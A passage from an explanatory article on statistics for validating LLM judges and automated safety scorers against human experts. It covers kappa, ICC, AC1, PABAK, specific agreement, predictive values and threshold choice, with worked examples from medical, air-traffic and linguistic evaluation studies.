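The sum in the numerator is the average squared difference between paired scores. The sum in the denominator is the average squared difference when the scores are paired at random, which equals the two variances plus the squared difference in means. Quadratic-weighted kappa therefore equals Lin's coefficient if the variances are calculated by dividing by the number of outputs rather than by one less.

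Weighted kappa is therefore no better at revealing rare misses. It gives large disagreements more weight, but the weights depend only on the size of a disagreement, not on where it falls on the scale. An answer that deserves a 1 and gets a 3 counts the same as one that deserves a 3 and gets a 5, even though the first mistake may let an overdose through and the second only overrates a mediocre answer.

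### MedHELM and its figure of 0.47

MedHELM, a collection of 35 tests of how well language models perform medical tasks, shows how much these choices can matter. In 13 of the tests, the models write free text. A jury of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) usually marks each text from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the final score is the mean of the nine marks. To check the jury, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) had 20 clinicians score 56 of the texts, with at least two per text. They report an ICC of 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians and call this good agreement.

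Before calculating it, they standardised the scores by subtracting each rater's own mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. They did this because each clinician scored only some of the texts, so differences between strict and generous clinicians would otherwise have added noise. But standardising also removes any leniency in the jury's scores and any tendency to bunch them together. The preprint describes the result as absolute agreement, although the formula it gives is the consistency version. Using the absolute-agreement version would have made little difference, because standardising had already given all the raters the same mean.

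The formula also gives the ICC for the average of two raters, here the jury and the clinicians' mean. If their standardised scores have the same variance, an ICC of 0.47 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.31. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.69, equivalent to correlations from 0.05 to 0.53. With 56 texts, the jury's scores might be almost unrelated to the clinicians' or fairly close to them.

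Bedi and colleagues also compare the jury's ICC of 0.47 with the average ICC for pairs of clinicians, which was slightly lower at 0.43. They take this as evidence that the jury can substitute for clinicians. But the comparison favours the jury, because each clinician was compared with one other clinician, while the jury was compared with the average of at least two, which is less noisy. An ICC of 0.43 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27 between two clinicians. If that is typical, a third clinician compared with the average of the other two would get an ICC of about 0.5, a little above the jury's.

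The jury's lead over simpler methods is just as uncertain. BERTScore had an ICC of 0.44 with the clinicians. When Bedi and colleagues split the texts into two tasks, ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE, agreed better with the clinicians than the jury did on notes written from doctor-patient conversations (0.45 against 0.31), and BERTScore did so on answers to patients' questions (0.67 against 0.63). The intervals for all these figures overlap widely, so 56 texts are probably too few to rank the methods.

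Low agreement does not by itself show that the jury is a bad scorer, because inconsistency among the experts can also cause it. Bland and Altman point out that if repeated readings with the old method vary a lot, even a perfect new method will not agree with it. If clinicians' scores correlate at only 0.27 with one another and their errors are independent, a scorer that measured the true quality of every text perfectly would still correlate at only about 0.65 with the average of two clinicians' scores. The jury's correlation of 0.31 is roughly half of that.

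However, the check leaves some of MedHELM's results untested. The models' scores for writing clinical notes range from 0.74 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores depend partly on how high the jury's marks are overall, which standardising removed from the comparison. Averaging the three criteria can also hide serious errors. A complete, clear note with the wrong dose might get a 1 for accuracy and a 5 for each of the other two criteria, which averages 3.67. The note would look acceptable even if the jury and the clinicians agreed perfectly on that score.

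### Leniency in practice

In one recent study, the difference in level between the two judges accounts for almost the whole gap between correlation and agreement. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026), nine language models played an air traffic controller talking to the pilot of a small plane over San Francisco Bay. GPT-5.5 marked the models' radio messages from 1 to 5, and a human expert then marked 180 of the same messages. The correlation between their scores for overall quality was 0.71, and the quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.60.

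The expert's marks were 0.79 points higher than GPT-5.5's on average. If the two raters' marks are about equally spread out, adding 0.79 to all of GPT-5.5's marks would raise weighted kappa to roughly 0.71, the same as the correlation. This estimate relies on weighted kappa having the same formula as Lin's coefficient.

Ghazanfari and colleagues argue that the judge errs in the safer direction because it is especially harsh on bad messages. Where the judge gave a 4 or 5, the expert's scores were 0.40 points higher on average, but where it gave a 1 or 2, they were 1.44 points higher. However, Bland and Altman warned against this kind of comparison. Sorting outputs by one rater's scores makes the difference between the raters depend on those scores, even if neither rater treats bad outputs differently. Some of the judge's lowest scores are low by chance, and the expert's scores for the same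 messages will tend to be closer to the average.

With a correlation of 0.71 and equal spreads, this effect alone should widen the gap by about 0.9 points between the judge's high and low groups, and the gap actually widened by 1.04. Sorting the messages by the expert's marks would probably reverse the pattern. On a straight-line fit, the two raters would give nearly the same marks to messages that the expert gave a 1, while the judge would be about 1.1 points harsher on those that the expert gave a 5. The judge is stricter on average, but the evidence that it is strictest on bad messages is weak. For a safeguard, it would be more useful to check what marks the judge gave to the messages that the expert considered unsafe.

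The true agreement is probably lower than the reported kappa of 0.60, because the expert's marking sheet showed the judge's scores next to the blank spaces. Ghazanfari and colleagues acknowledge that this likely inflated the figures. They also had only one expert, so they couldn't compare the judge's agreement with agreement between people. They call 0.60 "substantial", but in the conventional bands that *Judge's Verdict* sets out, 0.60 is moderate and substantial agreement starts at 0.61. The label matters less than the consequences of the disagreements, which no set of bands measures.

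A large disagreement about one message can have little effect on weighted kappa. GPT-5.5 gave one message a 1 overall, partly because it considered the runway traffic mentioned there to be invented, while the expert gave the message a 5 on every criterion, including safety. That is the largest disagreement the scale allows, on a question that could matter a great deal to a pilot. If the expert had also given the message a 1 overall, weighted kappa for the 180 messages would have risen by only about 0.02.

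The judges in *Judge's Verdict* were less prone to scoring consistently too high or too low. The paper tests kappa as well as correlation, and illustrates why with a made-up judge that scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. This judge has a correlation of 0.95 with human scores but a kappa of only 0.45. Among the 54 real judges, eleven of the twelve with the highest correlations were also among the twelve with the highest kappas. Meta's Llama 3 70B came first on correlation (0.880) and third on kappa (0.811).

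The task may explain this. Judges and people both compared an answer with a reference answer, and the people could give only 0, 0.5 or 1. That leaves less room for leniency than marking a radio message from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Correlation may therefore be an acceptable substitute for agreement on tightly defined tasks, but confirming this requires measuring both.

The second test in *Judge's Verdict* uses unweighted kappa, which penalizes a judge as much for giving half marks to a completely wrong answer as for giving it full marks. The number of judges in the top tier also depends on the cut-off. To qualify, a judge's kappa with the people had to be no more than one standard deviation below the people's average kappa with one another, and 27 judges met this test. *Judge's Verdict* reports that 18 would qualify with a cut-off of half a standard deviation, and 33 with 1.96 standard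 deviations. Three people marked each answer, so the standard deviation is based on only three pairs.

### Agreement within one point

Another common measure is adjacent agreement, the share of outputs on which the scorer and the experts are no more than one point apart. Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PatientAgentBench*, use it to validate a jury of two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The jury marks conversations between a simulated patient and an AI health agent that can book appointments and request prescriptions, scoring each from 1 to 5 on six aspects, including clinical safety. Eight clinicians marked 75 conversations, with two to four marks for each aspect. The jury was within a point of the clinicians' average mark on 79% to 93% of conversations, depending on the aspect. Vatanparvar and colleagues say this matches or exceeds the agreement between clinicians.

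The study avoids some of the air traffic study's problems. The clinicians couldn't see the jury's marks, and the sample covered the whole scale, with extra conversations from both ends. The clinicians' marks may still not have been fully independent of the jury's, because the clinicians first trained on other conversations, and the team analysed their disagreements with the jury after each round.

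Agreement within one point is a loose standard on a five-point scale. In PatientAgentBench a conversation passes if it gets a 3 or higher, so if the jury gives a 3 and the clinicians give a 2, they count as agreeing even though the jury passes the conversation and the clinicians fail it. If the clinicians' scores were spread evenly from 1 to 5, a scorer that gave everything a 3 would be within a point of them 60% of the time. The standard is even easier to meet when the system being tested is good. The jury gave 98% of Claude Opus 4.8's conversations a 3 or higher for safety, so a scorer that gave all of them a 4 without reading them would be within a point of the jury at least 98% of the time.

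The scoring rules also make agreement easier. When a conversation gives little chance to test some aspect, such as safety in a routine change of address, the rules give a default score of 4. The clinicians used the same rules, so agreement on these conversations mostly shows that both they and the automated scorer identified the case as routine.

In the 1,000-answer example, the scorer that misses all ten overdoses is within a point of the experts on 97.8% of answers, compared with 98.8% if it had caught them. The scorer that catches all ten but is a point too generous on ordinary answers is within a point on only 50.5%. Adjacent agreement is therefore misleading in the same way as concordance, and by a wider margin.

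PatientAgentBench requires a safety mark of 1 for certain failures, such as missing an emergency or giving no crisis hotline to a suicidal patient, however good the rest of the conversation is. Researchers can therefore take the conversations that the clinicians marked 1 and check what marks the jury gave them. This would test premise 3 directly, unlike measuring agreement over all 75 conversations.

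Combining the six aspects into an overall score can still hide a 1 for safety. Safety has the largest weight, 2.0 out of a total of 8.3, but a conversation that gets a 1 for safety and a 5 for everything else averages 4.04. The best of the ten models that Vatanparvar and colleagues tested averaged 4.25. They warn that the overall score is not a safety gate and advise looking at each aspect separately.

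## Agreement on categories when one is rare

A safeguard eventually has to turn its scores into a yes or a no, because an output either reaches the patient or goes to someone for checking. Many LLM judges skip the scores and return only a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe". With two labels there are no distances left to weigh, so quadratic-weighted kappa becomes ordinary kappa, and the whole comparison with the experts fits into four cells:

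| | Experts: serious error | Experts: no serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer flags the output | a | b |
| Scorer passes the output | c | d |

Cell a counts the errors that the scorer catches, b its false alarms, c its misses, and d the sound outputs that it passes. Several statistics condense these four counts into one number. Those that correct for chance give nearly the same result when the two categories are about equally common, but can give opposite results when one is rare.

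### Five measures on one table

Percent agreement is the share of all n outputs that get the same label from the scorer and the experts:

$$p_o = \frac{a+d}{n}$$

If 99% of outputs are sound, two raters who label at random will still agree most of the time, as long as both seldom flag anything. Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this. If the experts flag a share p<sub>E</sub> of the outputs and the scorer flags a share p<sub>S</sub>, independent labelling at those rates would produce an expected agreement of p<sub>e</sub>, and kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds it:

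$$p_e = p_E\,p_S + (1-p_E)(1-p_S) \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993, replaces a and d with their average, does the same with b and c, and calculates kappa on the new table. Both categories are then equally common and the expected agreement is 0.5, so

$$\text{PABAK} = 2p_o - 1$$

PABAK is therefore just percent agreement on a different scale.

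The statistician Kilem Gwet kept kappa's structure but changed the correction for chance. His coefficient, AC1, uses π, the average of p<sub>E</sub> and p<sub>S</sub>:

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - 2\pi(1-\pi)}{1-2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

Specific agreement makes no correction for chance and gives each category its own figure:

$$\text{positive agreement} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c} \qquad \text{negative agreement} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}$$

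Positive agreement is the chance that when one side flags an output, the other does too, averaged over the two sides. Machine-learning researchers call the same formula F1.

In an invented example, ten of 1,000 outputs contain a serious error, and three scorers, called Partial, Silent and Thorough, check all 1,000. Partial catches four of the errors and wrongly flags six sound outputs. Silent flags nothing. Thorough catches all ten errors and wrongly flags twelve sound outputs.

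| | Partial | Silent | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors caught | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False alarms | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Percent agreement | 98.8% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0 | 0.62 |
| PABAK | 0.976 | 0.980 | 0.976 |
| AC1 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Positive agreement | 0.40 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Negative agreement | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

Silent is slightly ahead on percent agreement, PABAK, AC1 and negative agreement, even though it labels everything "safe". Its 99.0% agreement is also higher than any of the 13 agreement rates that Li and colleagues compared.

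Kappa and positive agreement rank the three scorers correctly. For Partial, the experts and the scorer each flag 1% of outputs, so the agreement expected from random labelling at that rate is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802. A scorer can therefore gain at most 1.98 percentage points over random labelling. Partial gains 0.78 points, so its kappa is 0.78 / 1.98 = 0.39.

### Feinstein and Cicchetti's paradoxes

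Many researchers regard this behaviour of kappa as a defect. In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes, which Xie (2013) repeats in arguing for AC1. First, two raters can agree on almost everything and still get a low kappa, as Partial and the experts do. Second, for the same percent agreement, kappa can be higher if the raters use the categories at different rates. Partial and Thorough each disagree with the experts on twelve outputs, but Thorough's kappa is much higher, even though it flags 22 outputs while Partial and the experts each flag ten.

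Both results make sense if the rare category is a serious error. Partial's kappa is low because it missed six of the ten outputs that had one. Thorough's kappa is higher because all twelve of its disagreements are false alarms, while half of Partial's are misses.

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) illustrates the paradoxes with an example that motivates AC1. Two raters sort 125 people into "plus" and "minus". They agree on 118 people, or 94%, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet considers this counterintuitive because the raters obviously agree a great deal. AC1 for the same ratings is 0.94.

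However, all 118 agreements are on "plus". One rater gave a "minus" to two people and the other to five, with no overlap. If "minus" meant "contains a serious error", a hospital's two reviewers would never have flagged the same document. The negative coefficient describes that situation quite well.

Gwet derives AC1 from a model in which a rater either knows the right label and gives it, or doesn't know and in effect flips a coin. Agreement counts as chance only when at least one rater guessed. Gwet uses how evenly the labels are spread to estimate how often that happens. Guessing would produce about as many flags as passes, so raters who flag almost nothing can't have guessed much. For Partial, the estimate is that at least one rater guessed on about 4% of the outputs, so AC1 subtracts very little for chance.

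The model's weakness when the scorer is a safeguard is its assumption that raters who aren't guessing are right. An LLM judge that can't recognise a wrong dose passes the answer as confidently as any other instead of guessing at random, so its verdict counts as knowledge in Gwet's model. His analysis of kappa also assumes that each rater is equally accurate on both categories, whereas Partial correctly classifies 99.4% of the sound outputs and 40% of the dangerous ones.

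Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, raise the more basic objection that AC1 compares observed agreement with an expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. This is because 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two independent raters with the same flagging rate would disagree. For a fixed percent agreement, AC1 also rises as one category becomes rarer, whereas kappa falls because agreement by chance becomes more likely.

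In their most striking example, two raters each put 90% of cases in one category and agree on 80%. That is the lowest agreement possible at those rates, because the raters never choose the rare category for the same case. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. In the 1,000-output example, a program that flagged 1% of outputs at random would get an AC1 of about 0.98.

PABAK has a similar problem. Its defenders want a coefficient that doesn't fall merely because a category is rare, so they calculate what kappa would be if the categories were balanced. This requires knowing how the scorer would do on a balanced sample. In place of that information, PABAK uses the average of the two kinds of agreement. In Silent's table, cells a and d are 0 and 990, so PABAK changes both to 495, and a scorer that caught no errors is rated as if it had caught 495 out of 500.

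### Specific agreement

De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) criticize kappa in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, but don't try to repair it. They distinguish absolute measures, which describe how often raters agree, from relative measures, which also depend on how varied the sample is, as r does. Kappa is a relative measure, and they argue that a doctor who wants to know whether a colleague would make the same diagnosis needs an absolute one.

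De Vet and colleagues illustrate this with two tables modelled on a real study in which rheumatologists looked for joint damage progressing between pairs of X-rays. In both tables, two doctors agree on 38 of 46 patients, but kappa is 0.45 in one and 0.63 in the other. Specific agreement explains the difference. In the table with the lower kappa, the doctors agree 89% of the time on "progression", the common label, but only 56% of the time on "no progression". De Vet and colleagues say that percent agreement doesn't show this gap either, and that it is best to publish the full table.

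For rare serious errors, the dispute between kappa and positive agreement is mostly about presentation. A little algebra turns kappa into

$$\kappa = \frac{2(ad-bc)}{(a+b)(b+d)+(a+c)(c+d)}$$

If d is much larger than the other cells, only the terms containing d matter in the formula for kappa. The d then cancels, leaving 2a/(2a + b + c), which is positive agreement. This is why kappa and positive agreement are so close for Partial, at 0.39 and 0.40. De Vet and colleagues also concede that a relative measure is suitable for judging whether a test can pick out abnormal cases in a large population, as in screening. A safeguard has much the same purpose, so their argument against kappa is weaker here than in clinical consultations.

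Kappa and positive agreement share the fault of counting a miss and a false alarm almost equally. If Thorough had raised 20 false alarms, its kappa would have been 0.49, lower than the 0.57 for a scorer that caught only four of the ten errors but raised no false alarms. Most hospitals would surely rather have a nurse read 20 sound summaries than let six overdoses through, but no measure of agreement between two raters includes that preference.

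### One judge at two prevalences

Kappa's critics are right that the same scorer can get very different kappas on different samples. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic numbers. The study tested a judge on 1,285 exchanges between 112 Mayo Clinic patients and an AI assistant that answers questions before and after surgery. Two physicians labelled each exchange independently and settled their disagreements, with a third physician's help where necessary. Both the assistant and the judge ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

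The judge and the physicians labelled each response to a question within the assistant's remit as a good or faulty answer, and each response to a question outside it as a proper refusal or an improper answer. The judge gave the same label as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges, and kappa was 0.852. When Collaco and colleagues merged the four labels into "correct" and "incorrect", kappa was 0.837. The judge flagged 322 of the 357 incorrect responses (90.2%) and 50 of the 928 correct ones (5.4%).

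Incorrect responses made up 28% of this sample, so they weren't rare. If the judge worked exactly as well on 1,000 responses of which only ten were incorrect, it would catch about nine of them and raise about 53 false alarms. Its kappa would fall to 0.24. A far worse judge, which caught only two of the ten and wrongly flagged four correct responses, would get the same kappa. So a low kappa on a rare category shows that something is wrong, but we can't tell from it whether the scorer misses errors or raises false alarms.

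AC1 doesn't solve this problem either. It would be 0.94 for the judge that catches nine errors and 0.99 for the one that catches two.

The study had no separate category for unsafe answers, so the 90.2% figure also doesn't measure how well the judge identified them. The label for a faulty answer covered wrong or inappropriate advice and failures to send a patient to emergency care, but also incomplete answers, needless referrals to emergency care, and cases where the assistant couldn't answer because it found no information. The judge reported how severe any safety concern was, but the published comparison with the physicians uses only the four labels.

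The judge recognised 294 of 324 faulty answers (90.7%) and 28 of 33 improper answers to questions outside the remit (84.9%, confidence interval 72.6% to 97.1%). It labelled the remaining 35 as good answers or proper refusals. Some of these may have been dangerous and others merely vague. Collaco and colleagues reviewed the 50 cases where the physicians accepted an answer and the judge called it faulty, and found that the judge often faulted answers for not being specific enough. They report no such review of the 35 misses, which are the cases a hospital would most want to know about.

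Their "category-specific agreement" also differs from de Vet and colleagues' specific agreement. Theirs is the share of the physicians' labels that the judge reproduced, so it ignores cases where the judge used a label and the physicians didn't. For proper refusals it is 95.5% (42 of 44). But the judge used that label 51 times, and the physicians considered seven of the nine extra answers faulty. Specific agreement for proper refusals is 88%.

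### Why verbal labels don't transfer

The conventional bands come from Landis and Koch, who call agreement "fair" from 0.21 to 0.40, "substantial" starting at 0.61, and "almost perfect" above 0.80. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary, though they still recommended them as a useful guideline.

The bands do not adjust for prevalence. The Mayo Clinic judge would drop from "almost perfect" to "fair" if incorrect responses became rare, even if it recognised them just as well. A good label also does not guarantee that a scorer catches most errors. A scorer that finds five of the ten serious errors in 1,000 outputs and raises no false alarms has a kappa of 0.66, which is labelled "substantial" agreement.

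Landis and Koch's labels lose what meaning they had when they are applied to AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, applied their bands to AC1. According to Vach and Gerke, many others followed, although AC1 is usually higher than kappa and often much higher. *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, which checks what Norwegian patients report after tonsil surgery, applies the bands to both coefficients and relies on AC1 and percent agreement when AC1 and kappa differ. By that rule, Silent's agreement with the experts would be "almost perfect".

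Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could be useful with its own bands. It may suit cases where both categories matter equally and the raters' mistakes resemble coin flips. Neither condition is likely to hold for a safeguard.

### High agreement with few errors found

Real judges have produced a result close to Silent's. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied test items made of two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, only one of which is supposed to be acceptable. Native speakers sometimes disagree with the test's author, and test authors want to find the pairs where this happens. Tang and Qu asked whether LLMs could replace people in finding them.

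In the English set, about 20 people judged each of 348 pairs. In 19 pairs (5.5%), at most half of the judges chose the sentence the author intended. These pairs are called faulty here, though Tang and Qu caution that dialect differences could explain some of them. Three LLMs (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) also chose the better sentence in each pair. Tang and Qu drew panels of one, three or five people from the human judges, then compared the choices of the LLMs and panels with the majority choice of the remaining judges.

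| | Agreement with the human majority | Share of faulty pairs caught | F1 (positive agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 0.24 |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 0.37 |
| Single LLMs | 93.7% to 95.3% | 9% to 20% | 0.15 to 0.22 |
| Majority of the three LLMs | 94.9% | 11% | 0.16 |

Each of the three LLMs agreed with the majority more often than the five-person panel did, but caught fewer than half as many faulty pairs as a single person. Together they flagged only 1.7% of pairs. A program that approved every pair would have agreed with the majority roughly 95% of the time, about as often as the best LLM.

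The sample contains only 19 faulty pairs, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. When the LLMs rated each sentence separately, they caught more of the faulty pairs (38% to 52%) but raised many more false alarms. The best LLM under that method had a lower F1 than a panel of three people, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.30 to 0.15. The LLMs choosing between sentences did better on a larger set of Quebec French pairs, 112 of which were faulty. They caught 38% to 46% of the faulty pairs, while one person caught 50%, but their F1 scores were slightly higher than that person's because they raised fewer false alarms.

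Tang and Qu also examined the false alarms, pairs that had human support but were flagged by the LLM method chosen for the main test. Ten smaller language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on these pairs than on the pairs the method accepted. Removing the flagged pairs would therefore make the test easier for the kind of system it is supposed to examine.

### A perfect kappa from one event

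A rare category can also make kappa look too good. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery* (Karaca, Başer and colleagues, 2026), two oral surgeons independently assessed 120 chatbot answers about complications of wisdom tooth removal. Both marked the same single answer as potentially harmful, because it advised stopping the blood thinner warfarin immediately and only afterwards made this conditional on consulting the prescribing doctor. Their kappa for harmful advice was 1.000.

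If one surgeon had overlooked that answer, they would still have agreed on 119 of the 120 answers, but kappa would have dropped from 1 to 0, and AC1 only from 1 to 0.99. Defenders of AC1 could fairly call kappa's instability absurd, but AC1's stability comes from the 119 harmless answers. Karaca and colleagues advise caution about their perfect kappa because one harmful answer gives almost no evidence about whether the surgeons would agree on the next one.

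The surgeons also judged whether each answer recognised the complication in question, and decided that all 120 did. Kappa is undefined here because the expected agreement is 1, so the formula divides zero by zero. Karaca and colleagues report that kappa was impossible to estimate and say that this result isn't evidence of perfect reliability. PABAK and AC1 would both be exactly 1, but this would show only that the surgeons never used the other label.

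### Overall agreement across several categories

When a judge sorts outputs into more than two categories, good agreement on the common ones can hide complete failure on the others. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026) studied whether a model reasons differently after quantisation, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory. They used Llama 3.3 70B to sort 30,000 pieces of reasoning into six categories, one for sound reasoning and five for kinds of failure. To check its consistency, they compared two independent LLM passes over 600 outputs, and the labels matched 71.3% of the time.

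| Category | Outputs | Agreement between the two passes |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 227 | 90.3% |
| Right answer, but incomplete reasoning | 73 | 82.2% |
| Skipped steps or unjustified leaps | 155 | 80.6% |
| Sound reasoning from a false premise | 85 | 38.8% |
| An early error carried through the rest | 36 | 0% |
| Right intermediate answer, then needless further steps | 13 | 7.7% |

These figures measure agreement between LLM verdicts, not accuracy. But if two passes never agree that an early error spoiled the rest of the reasoning, at least one of them must be wrong each time either reports this. Vague definitions probably aren't to blame, because two people who labelled a separate sample of 300 outputs had an overall kappa of 0.906, and a kappa of 1.000 on each of the four categories in which the model's answer is wrong. Those perfect values could rest on only a few outputs in the rarer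 categories, as they did with the oral surgeons.

The failure on rare categories affects the study's conclusions. Oladri and colleagues report that, under the strongest compression, carried-through errors fell from 15.8% of one small model's wrong answers to almost none, while skipped steps rose from 44% to 78%. Part of that finding depends on a category that the two passes never assigned to the same output. Oladri and colleagues say they treat results for the two least consistent categories as less certain, which was possible only because they calculated agreement for each category.

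## Detection, false alarms and what a flag is worth

Measures of agreement such as kappa give the same result if the scorer's and the experts' labels are swapped. Testing a scorer as a safeguard requires taking the experts' labels as the reference standard and counting the scorer's misses and false alarms separately. Medical researchers have long tested diagnostic methods this way.

The test uses the four cells from the previous section: a errors caught, b false alarms, c misses and d sound outputs passed. Sensitivity is the share of serious errors that the scorer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags:

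$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{a}{a+c} \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{b}{b+d}$$

Medical papers usually report specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. Neither specificity nor the detection rate means much alone, because a program can get a perfect detection rate by flagging every output, or perfect specificity by flagging none.

Both rates start from what an output really contains, which nobody knows when a flag arrives. The person who has to act on the flag needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged outputs that do contain a serious error. The negative predictive value is the share of passed outputs that are sound:

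$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{a}{a+b} \qquad \text{negative predictive value} = \frac{d}{c+d}$$

*Diagnostic tests 1* (Altman and Bland, 1994) gives the example of a liver scan that was positive for 231 of 258 patients with an abnormal liver, a sensitivity of 90%, and for 32 of 86 patients with a normal one, a false-alarm rate of 37%. *Diagnostic tests 2* (Altman and Bland, 1994) reports a positive predictive value of 88% from the same data. The value is that high partly because three quarters of the patients had an abnormal liver. In a clinic where only a quarter did, it would be 45%.

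### Predictive value when errors are rare

If π is the prevalence of serious errors, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi + \text{false-alarm rate}\times(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a scorer has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, about the same as the Mayo Clinic judge in the previous section. It checks 10,000 outputs, of which 100 contain a serious error. It flags 90 of the 100 with errors and 495 of the 9,900 sound outputs, so only 90 of its 585 flags, or 15%, are right.

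| Prevalence | Flags that are right | Passed outputs that are sound | The same, for a program that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| 10% | 67% | 98.8% | 90% |
| 5% | 49% | 99.4% | 95% |
| 1% | 15% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

A flag multiplies the odds of an error by the ratio of the sensitivity to the false-alarm rate. Here the sensitivity is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, so the ratio is 18. At 1% prevalence, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 18:99, which means that about 15% of flags are right. Catching every error would raise that share only to 17%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate at the same sensitivity would raise it to 27%. For half of the flags to be right at 90% sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9%.

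The negative predictive value is the least informative of these figures when errors are rare. If 1% of outputs contain errors, as in the example, a developer could truthfully report that 99% of the outputs a scorer passed were sound, even if the scorer never flagged anything. Comparing the share of passed outputs that contain errors with the prevalence is more useful. In the example, about 0.1% of passed outputs contain errors, compared with 1% of all outputs.

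These calculations assume that sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stay the same when prevalence changes. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) cites a review of 23 meta-analyses which found that medical tests tend to have lower specificity where the disease is more common, while their sensitivity hardly changes. If automated scorers are similar, the false-alarm rate measured on a validation sample with many errors will be somewhat higher than the rate in use.

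### Where to set the threshold

Many scorers return a number, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it becomes a flag. Bloom counted a behaviour as present if it scored at least 7 out of 10, and PatientAgentBench failed conversations that scored below 3 out of 5. Moving the threshold changes both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with mammography. If radiologists follow up every woman whose probability of cancer is at least 5%, they might find 80% of cancers and falsely alarm 20% of healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might raise these figures to 95% and 50%.

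For this reason, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) argue in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* that a risk model has no single sensitivity. The better threshold depends on how common the condition is and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a scorer with the mammography rates checked 1,000 outputs at 1% prevalence, lowering its threshold would catch 1.5 more errors and raise 297 more false alarms, or about 200 for each extra error caught.

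The costs lead directly to a rule. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, B the benefit of catching an error, and p the probability that an output contains one. Flagging the output gains pB on average and costs (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile when

$$p \ge \frac{C}{C+B}$$

Wynants and colleagues apply this to a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They estimate that severe illness or death follows in 95% of cases if doctors miss a cancer and in 15% if they find it, so B is 80. Operating unnecessarily on a benign tumour causes severe complications in about 5% of cases, so C is 5. The threshold is therefore 5/85, or about 6%.

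The same rule shows when a scorer is worth using. In the example with 10,000 outputs, staff who check every flagged output face 5.5 false alarms for each error they find. If they also check the 9,415 outputs that the scorer passed, they find the ten remaining errors, with about 940 needless checks for each. The scorer is therefore useful to a hospital that considers catching an error worth between about 6 and 940 needless checks. If catching an error is worth fewer than about 6, staff should check nothing, and if it is worth more than about 940, they should check every output. A hospital could plausibly choose to check every output when the error is a tenfold overdose in a discharge summary.

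Researchers often ignore whether misses or false alarms are more serious. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences. At two of the three, accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers. Accuracy is percent agreement with the reference standard, so choosing a scorer by accuracy treats misses and false alarms as equally serious. Habibzadeh recommends a measure that also treats them equally, the number of cases a test handles for each mistake. In the example with 10,000 outputs, it is about 20 for the scorer and 100 for a program that flags nothing. Habibzadeh acknowledges that misses and false alarms seldom matter equally and also gives a weighted version.

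The rule requires a probability, and an LLM judge's score usually isn't one. When Ghafouri asked judges for the probability that an action was unsafe, many gave a high number alongside a verdict of "safe", apparently to express confidence in the verdict. Even a well-calibrated probability is correct only at the prevalence for which it was calibrated. A score that corresponds to an 80% chance of error when half the outputs contain errors corresponds to only about a 4% chance when 1% do.

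Lowering the threshold also can't help if the error doesn't affect the score, as with the ten overdoses that got a 4 out of 5 in the earlier example.

### Why a high sensitivity may not mean detection

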